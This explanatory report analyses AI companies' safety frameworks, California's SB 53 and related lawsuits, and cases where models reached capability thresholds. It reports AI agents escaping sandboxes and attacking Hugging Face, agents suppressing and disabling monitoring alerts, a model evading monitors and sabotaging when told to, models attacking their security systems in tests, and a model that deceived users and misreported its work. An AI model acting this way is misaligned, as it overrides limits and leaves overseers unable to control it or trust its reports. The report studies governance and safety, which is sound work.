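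Critics made a similar complaint about the form of the policies. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the resemblance makes the science of testing AI look more mature than it is. The policies also described what a dangerous model could do but didn't estimate how much risk would remain with safeguards in place. American regulators, by contrast, expect the designers of a nuclear reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. A reader told that a model is at "Level 2" has no comparable figure. Critics feared that politicians would miss the difference and conclude that AI could be made safe without slowing its development.

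Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR (then called ARC Evals), wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action by companies isn't enough and that a competent state would regulate immediately. He still supported the policies because he expected them to make good regulation easier, by giving officials information about existing practice and something to improve on. In the comments, one defender of the policies did not know whether companies could be made to pause even when there was evidence of danger. The people closest to the idea were often more careful about its limits than outsiders would likely guess from its name.

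Karnofsky makes a related argument for the new policy. He says that when a company states what safety would require, officials can use its recommendations if the politics change, even if no company would follow them alone. He admits that officials might instead dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, since the companies don't plan to follow them, or conclude that safety can't be left to companies. He thinks both reactions would be based on something true, and he would rather officials knew it.

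So far the argument has only partly held up. California, New York and the European Union have started to require companies to publish frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success for its policy. But Karnofsky concedes that nobody has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, officials care a lot about whether a measure is feasible without slowing the industry, so they give weight to what a company actually does and very little to what it recommends.

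Officials who wanted to adopt Anthropic's recommendations would also find them less specific than they might hope. Karnofsky compares the approach to drug regulation, in which a manufacturer has to make the case that its product is safe. Anthropic likewise says developers should make "a strong argument", but leaves officials to decide what counts as one.

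## What changes when the law enforces a company's own standard

The law can hold a company to its published safety standard in two ways. A framework statute requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Consumer protection law treats a false claim about safety like any other false claim a business makes to the public.

Suppose a company writes that it tests every new model for its ability to help people make weapons, and then releases one without testing it. Under a framework statute, the state only has to show that the company broke its own rule, whereas under consumer law it has to show that the statement was likely to mislead people. Either case would be harder to win if the company had written that it tests models "where practicable".

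Consumer law also covers a chief executive's interviews and blog posts, but it doesn't oblige a company to publish anything. A framework statute does.

### What SB 53 requires

California passed the first American framework statute, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

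The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to define but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. A company that learns to train models more efficiently could build a dangerous one while staying below the law's threshold. To account for this, the legislature required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027.

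A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Five are familiar from the voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to serious incidents. The other five are how the company manages the risks of models it uses internally, draws on existing standards, reviews its assessments before a release, updates the framework and makes sure that staff carry it out.

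The law determines which subjects a company's standard must cover, but not how strict the standard must be about them. For example, a company that wrote "we may consult outside experts" would probably have met the requirement to cover outside assessors.

By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain this. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be hard to defend, because the law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless their access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Calling a release experimental wouldn't exempt it if the public was simply using the model.

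The law also bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

That exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself. A company that misses a deadline in its framework has broken the law even if it sincerely tried to meet it, though it may escape liability for publishing a sincere overestimate of its safeguards. The penalty depends on severity, so a small breach should bring a small one, but a company's lawyers will still notice that precise promises carry more risk than honest descriptions.

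The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it.

Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, but they must review them every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law's wording seems to let a company weaken a rule, release a model that would have broken the old rule, and publish the new one a few weeks later. Anthropic has voluntarily made a stricter promise, to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

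### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists New York and Illinois as states with similar rules inspired by California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. As signed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

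The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. As METR (2025) points out, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term the code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A European regulator can therefore object that a framework is too weak even if the company follows it fully, while a Californian prosecutor can't, so long as the framework covers the ten subjects.

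The public may see less of a European framework, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of a framework it maintains under the European code. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company risks a far larger fine under the Act than from a single Californian penalty.

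### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It sets tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these categories. For example, a model reaches Tier 3 for loss of control if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably detect it evading human control.

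In September 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections matching the four categories and did not mention the tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then had to follow those rules.

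OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. It still called that framework "the foundation" of its approach.

The accusation is partly overstated. Forlini describes the framework as a promise to put every new model in a tier in each of the four categories, but OpenAI says only that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory. OpenAI never expressly promises to publish a model's tier.

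OpenAI does write, however, that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result by release day. If it made no such assessment, it is hard to see how it reviewed the tiers for each category. OpenAI could answer that an assessment wasn't practicable, but it would then have to explain why it launched the model without one.

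The company has a better defence on weapons and cyberattacks, because its older framework covers many of the same risks. The test for Tier 2 on biological and chemical weapons is also the older framework's test for a "High" rating, so the two ratings roughly correspond. Loss of control has no equivalent rating. According to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, and the two texts overlap there mainly on AI systems that improve themselves.

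California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have responded publicly to this complaint. He was formally investigating the attack on Hugging Face and monitoring more broadly whether AI companies obeyed state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, he said he was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The Midas Project can't bring an SB 53 claim in court itself if he decides not to act on the missing tiers.

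The Midas Project had made an earlier accusation in February, about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack abilities "High", the first time it gave any model that rating. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

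OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", and Fortune reports that the company had tried to clarify the rule in the model's safety report.

OpenAI may well have meant the rule that way from the start, but a company is barely bound by a rule if it can decide what the rule means once it becomes inconvenient. A court would not have to accept the company's reading. It might ask whether a clarification that removes the need for a safeguard is a material change, which SB 53 would require the company to justify.

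According to the Midas Project, companies across the industry tend to break commitments that would delay a release. But because it collects violations, its cases can't show how often companies delay a release to keep a commitment.

### Why OpenAI keeps two frameworks

In February The Midas Project based its legal accusation on the Preparedness Framework. Since May the duty to comply has applied mainly to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI calls "our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. The newer framework omits the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability, so if OpenAI broke that promise today, Bonta would find it harder to bring a case for failing to follow a framework.

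OpenAI says it keeps the older Preparedness Framework alongside a separate legal document because the framework goes beyond the law in places, can define catastrophic risk differently, and doesn't depend on how much computation went into a model. These are fair reasons. If every sentence in the framework could lead to a penalty, OpenAI might remove the ones the law doesn't require. Having a separate legal document reduces the pressure to do so.

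The two frameworks are not completely separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and a prosecutor could quote this to argue that both are binding. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to any company document, so OpenAI can't safely publish a promise it doesn't intend to keep. But if it intends to keep the promise and later changes its mind, it probably hasn't misled anyone in the legal sense.

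The arrangement can mislead readers. People who heard in September that OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" would reasonably have assumed that the rating came from the framework the law enforces.

### Lawsuits over safety claims

Consumer law has produced more lawsuits than SB 53. Several officials and groups sued AI companies in October and November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on whether their claims are true.

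On 14 October, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and that the company violated each state's consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana are also suing, alleging that OpenAI made misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. The eight states filed separately so that each could use its own law, and Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraskans.

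These cases mainly concern everyday dangers, such as false medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, though the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the states also object to agents capable of hacking. The disputed statements are assurances about a product that millions of people use, rather than thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. If the states win, the rulings would show how specific an assurance must be before a court treats it as deceptive, and companies would also take this into account when writing their frameworks.

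California's own suit is closer to the subject of those frameworks. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. He also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

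In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave people misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

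A sentence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a safety document could become evidence in such a case. It reads "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited access to the outside. Two months later, OpenAI's agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the passage is about protecting model weights from insiders, or that "by default" allows exceptions. But someone reading that sentence would have been unlikely to expect that hundreds of agents could get out.

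The gap between 80 and 27 incidents matters legally if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list. A company that describes the incidents it lists as examples hasn't lied about the total.

Bonta relies on two legal grounds, and the title page of his complaint does not cite SB 53 for either. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. The nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety, because it depends on the danger and not on what the company said.

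The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it takes 400 violations to match the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because a misleading sentence could count once or once for every person it misled. Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost it far more than the fines.

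OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem every major AI company has found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect the civil penalties that the state can, and they have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

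Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety reassurances were false. The groups instead argue, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, that the companies' warnings are true and that the companies are therefore knowingly exposing the public to an unacceptable danger. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could destroy humanity, and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

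A company can avoid a claim like Bonta's by making sure its reassurances are accurate. Accuracy doesn't protect it from the groups' argument, which gets stronger the more frankly a company describes the danger. Most of the statements the groups quote in the complaint's introduction come from executives, research papers and financial filings, but a candid risk report would support their argument just as well.

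### Whether enforcement leads companies to write less

A cautious lawyer who read these laws and complaints might well advise a company to promise less. If companies take that advice, enforcement could weaken the standards it is meant to make reliable.

The argument assumes that companies are free to decide how strict their frameworks are, and that vague promises are safer for them than precise ones. It also assumes that breaking a precise promise would hurt a company more than making it would help through trust, recruitment or good relations with officials. Finally, it assumes that the people who worry about legal costs can influence the wording.

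SB 53 lets companies choose their own wording, and the dispute over the missing tiers shows how useful a phrase like "where appropriate and practicable" can be to a defendant. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's Frontier Governance Framework and helps decide which ones are needed. Material updates go to the board's safety committee for oversight.

The premise about cost is weaker, at least for SB 53. Suppose a precise promise is worth $5 million to a company in trust and recruitment, and the company thinks there is a one in five chance that it will break the promise. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $200,000, so the promise is still worth making. If breaking the promise would instead lead to a consumer lawsuit costing $100 million, the expected cost is $20 million, and the company's lawyers will want the promise removed. Consumer law may therefore do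 more than SB 53 to make companies write cautiously, although it was never designed for safety frameworks.

Of the texts written since the law took effect, OpenAI's newer framework is the best available evidence. It is full of hedges. For example, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts and applies measures "as appropriate". These hedges and the lack of a promise to stop development fit the prediction.

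But OpenAI also wrote about subjects that its older framework doesn't treat as separate categories, including manipulation and loss of control. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. It also promises to assess the framework every year and publish its reasons for material changes, as the law requires. Overall, OpenAI covered more subjects in looser language and kept its firmer promises in a document with less legal force.

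The looser language may have little to do with the law. Before SB 53 passed, xAI had already dropped its specific thresholds and Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for a looser policy at Anthropic. Companies evidently have other reasons to avoid precise promises, such as not knowing what their next models will be able to do. A proper test would compare how covered and uncovered companies changed their standards after January 2026, but only a handful of companies are covered, and they differ from the rest in many ways.

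Companies also can't protect themselves by saying nothing. SB 53 requires them to publish assessments for each new model, and a company that plays down a known risk may be making a misleading statement. This limits the damage if the advocacy groups' lawsuit makes executives afraid to speak frankly, but a company can still comply by publishing a dry summary with much less information than Anthropic's current risk reports.

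### Minimum contents, outside checks and fixed duties

Legislators could prevent some of this by requiring each framework to name the person who can stop a release, state at least one threshold for every risk it covers, and give a date for publishing results. A company couldn't protect itself by leaving these things out, because the omission would be a violation. Officials could draw the rules from existing frameworks, since SaferAI found good provisions on governance scattered among them.

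Minimum contents work less well where nobody knows the right answer. If a law had made the tests in Anthropic's first policy compulsory, they would have been harder to change. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that governments can entrench ineffective policies if they act too early. In their view, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it puts the law into practice.

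They prefer to trust companies to design their own safety practices and have government bodies verify the companies' claims. They concede that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models before this can work well. Several contributors have since taken jobs at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and at the California Office of Emergency Services, the government body that receives the incident reports.

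Verification would help most with claims about conduct, such as whether a company ran a test. It would help less with weak wording, because a vague framework is easy to follow. Auditors therefore need the power to judge whether a framework is good enough, as well as whether the company followed it, and they need a standard to judge it against. Europe's "state-of-the-art" requirement provides such a standard, though what counts as best practice might decline if all the leading companies weakened their frameworks together.

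The state can also impose duties that don't depend on what a company has written. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for such duties, becoming the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

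*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to pass something narrower than his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

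OpenAI had its own reasons to make the request, since it was about to face an official investigation and a rule for every developer would bind its rivals too. A fixed duty to monitor models would still be an improvement, because no company could escape it by editing its framework.

The request was narrow, however. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes what happened to Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The definition would not obviously cover that problem, because it need not involve an outside party.

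## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

When a company's model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to do what it promised when the danger was hypothetical, and it often has to do so just before a release. The two best-documented cases are Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's in August and September 2026.

A standard changed what a company did at a threshold if it called for a costly action that the company took and probably would not have taken otherwise. The cost is the best clue that the company would not have acted otherwise, because a company doesn't need a rule to make it do something cheap or profitable. But a company may also take a costly action for other reasons, such as a frightening accident or government pressure.

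A company that does half of what it promised fails the second part of this test, even if it would have done nothing without the promise.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model could give novices significant help in making weapons, as it had for earlier models, though it had not found that the model could do so. The policy then in force required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

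Filters now screened conversations with Opus 4 for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, mainly biological weapons. Most users would have noticed little, but some got refusals when they asked harmless scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, did not have the ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic could still argue that it was below the threshold.

Anthropic followed its policy and put the filters on only the stronger of the two models. This is useful evidence that the policy affected its decision, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have filtered both models, and one that only wanted to please customers would have filtered neither. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a company without a policy might also have protected only its strongest model. But commercial motives mostly weighed against the filters, and Karnofsky credits the policy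 with getting them built. The activation passes all four parts of the test, with some doubt about the last.

Nothing public suggests, however, that Anthropic had to delay Opus 4. It had the safeguards ready, under a security standard it had loosened slightly that month. The case is good evidence that a threshold can make a company prepare safeguards, but little evidence about whether one can make it delay a release.

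### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had to wait because it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Critical is the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

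OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

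Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, part of which followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Much of the slowdown was in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Together with a third post on 1 September, the paper provides a fairly complete list of the steps OpenAI took.

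| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From immediately after the attack; OpenAI then cleared each job separately | Hugging Face attack |
| RL training of models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August; a significant number of jobs were still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical rating |
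| The largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | Until 28 August | Apparently both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not stated |

The third post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

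OpenAI announced in the same post that its safeguards were now good enough for it to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model at the time. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

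OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyberattack abilities. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discloses a weakness in the company's case for release. It reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and uses monitoring as a second layer of protection. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of failures in its tests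 "does not establish reliability across settings".

It is hard to say how much the slowdown cost OpenAI. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave only one figure, for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Axios noted that the planned release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how far it slipped. A short delay isn't necessarily a bad sign. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than wait for a fixed period.

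### What the framework required

OpenAI presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities advanced faster than safety. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on the company's behalf that it would slow or stop work it couldn't make safe, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". Critics say the pause was narrower than the 2023 framework required, but OpenAI had replaced that framework in April 2025 with a version that has different rules.

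In the 2023 framework, OpenAI committed that by the time a model reached Critical risk, it would have enough protection in place to reduce the remaining risk to "high". Until it had that protection, the company could continue safety work but could not make the model more capable. In one of the framework's examples, which closely matches Astra's case, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until the protections are ready.

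The 2025 rule is blunter and has no exception for safety work. If a model has Critical cyberattack abilities, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical abilities when it published this text. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and no new version appears to have come out before Astra did.

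Read literally, the 2025 text required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only part of the work, and in mid-August some of Astra's training and testing continued under the new controls, which the company said it had "defined and started implementing".

It would be a weak defence for OpenAI to say that it did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out, and the Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. A stronger defence would be that the halt appears in a column of "guidelines", while the main text requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

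OpenAI's best defence is that the new controls supplied the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. A halt is meant to keep a company from developing a dangerous model without adequate protection, and pausing only the unprotected work largely does that. But on this account, OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding which of its own projects met it, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with.

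The critics have a good argument about timing under the 2023 text. OpenAI had promised protection by the time a model reached the Critical level, and in the framework's example it had six months' warning. But it learned from tests run over a few days that Astra might already be at that level. Astra probably had some of the same abilities earlier, when weaker controls applied.

The 2023 text also has parts that favour OpenAI. It allowed development to continue once the protections were adequate. Its first definition of Critical ability was also harder to meet, because a model had to be able to exploit flaws "across all software projects", whereas the 2025 version requires only that it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra might not have met the older definition, although the alternative definition, based on new kinds of attack, was the same in both versions.

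The Astra case therefore passes the first part of the test, because OpenAI took the kind of action its framework called for. It fails the second part because OpenAI did less than the framework called for.

OpenAI plans to cover both training and release in the new version and to involve outside organisations as its approach develops. It has good reasons for a rewrite, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing and much of the 2025 text is about release. But a company that rewrites a rule while being restricted by it has an obvious interest in the result. Readers can check whether the new version keeps the instruction to halt, and whether OpenAI has written down the next set of safeguards before it needs them.

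### Separating the framework from the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack alone would have caused the slowdown, the framework deserves little credit for it.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the attack. The company says so in *Path to Astra*, as does Seetharaman, who reported on the announcement. The order of events also fits. Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios places his talk a little before the Astra announcement, in the same week, which suggests the slowdown was under way before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

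The attack also led OpenAI to monitor models that its earlier rules had missed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. Any safeguard that depends on a threshold has this weakness, since the company has to recognise the danger before the safeguard applies. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, whether or not it has a Critical rating.

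The framework more likely prompted the measures specific to Astra. The system card describes strict controls introduced after the Hugging Face attack, followed by further safeguards once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical. These included encrypting saved copies of the model, tightening access to them, and monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, including outside training and testing. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and at first gave access only to a limited group. Astra had no part in the attack, so the immediate reason for these steps was how a test result compared with a published threshold.

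Even in this case, the attack probably helped. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems, so stricter rules for Astra were easier to introduce than they would have been a few months earlier. Its managers had also just seen what a less capable model could do. Other pressures could have mattered too. The Trump administration was working on a process for reviewing models before release, and OpenAI was preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public. An accident with a model known to be dangerous could have damaged the company's standing with officials and investors.

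Without a framework, OpenAI would very probably still have paused training for two weeks after the attack. It would probably also have tightened security around Astra, though perhaps less formally and less publicly. If the attack had not happened, the framework would still have required OpenAI to act on the Astra result, but the company might have interpreted "halt" even more narrowly. The framework therefore most likely added safeguards to a slowdown caused by the attack.

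OpenAI announced the possible Critical rating on 7 August, less than a day after reaching its conclusion. The framework gave the company a recognised name for the danger, but publishing it that early was OpenAI's own choice. The company had promised to publish test results for major releases, but not to announce a possible Critical rating weeks beforehand.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Later in September, OpenAI held back another model, though no clear rule required it to. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October as the next model for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI cancelled it after safety tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the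 bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation and for describing its work to users.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks appears to contain that bar. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty, and OpenAI presents a model's honesty as part of one possible argument, among several, that a company's safeguards work. The Frontier Governance Framework includes deception in its tiers for loss of control but does not require a model to pass an honesty test before release. Jain spoke of a very high safety bar for anything OpenAI releases but, as far as the report shows, did not cite a published rule.

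If GPT-6.1 had Critical cyberattack abilities like its predecessor, a general rule still required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards against the model acting on its own. The argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra relied heavily on that model's good behaviour and would have been harder to make for one that strayed outside its instructions and misreported its work. So the framework may have required OpenAI to fix GPT-6.1, hold it back or add other safeguards. It is impossible to say which without knowing the model's rating and how badly it did on the tests.

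The case fails the first part of the test, or at best passes it weakly. But OpenAI plainly took the action, and it was probably costly, since the company gave up a new product shortly before its developer conference. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers who give a model long tasks need to know what it has done. A model that lies about its work is both more dangerous and a worse product.

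OpenAI was evidently willing to hold back a model for safety that autumn without a specific published rule. This makes it more likely that the company would have taken the August measures to protect Astra even without its framework. But the two decisions came only weeks apart and both followed the Hugging Face attack, so the second may be weak evidence of how OpenAI would have acted in a calmer year.

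### Pressure to judge a model below the threshold

A strict rule can also lead a company to decide that the rule doesn't apply. Suppose that treating a dangerous model as safe would do 100 units of harm on average, and that the company would lose 10 units by declaring the threshold crossed, whether or not the model is dangerous. A company that weighs the harm against the loss should declare the threshold crossed if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If it would lose 90 units instead, because the declaration means months without a release, it will wait until the chance is above 90%. A company that estimated a 40% chance based on the evidence would declare the threshold crossed in the first case but not in the second.

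A threshold is supposed to separate judging what a model can do from deciding what to do about it. But the same people often do both. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the evidence, and at OpenAI a group of company leaders advises the management, which decides. They know how a rating will affect the company before they give it.

Karnofsky reports feeling this pressure at Anthropic over the ASL-4 safeguards, but he says the company never made an unreasonable call. He was close enough to know, and his admission that the pressure existed makes him more believable. But his assurance doesn't rule out bias. Where the evidence is unclear, several calls can be reasonable, and if a company always chose the most convenient of them, its judgements as a whole would be biased even though each one was reasonable.

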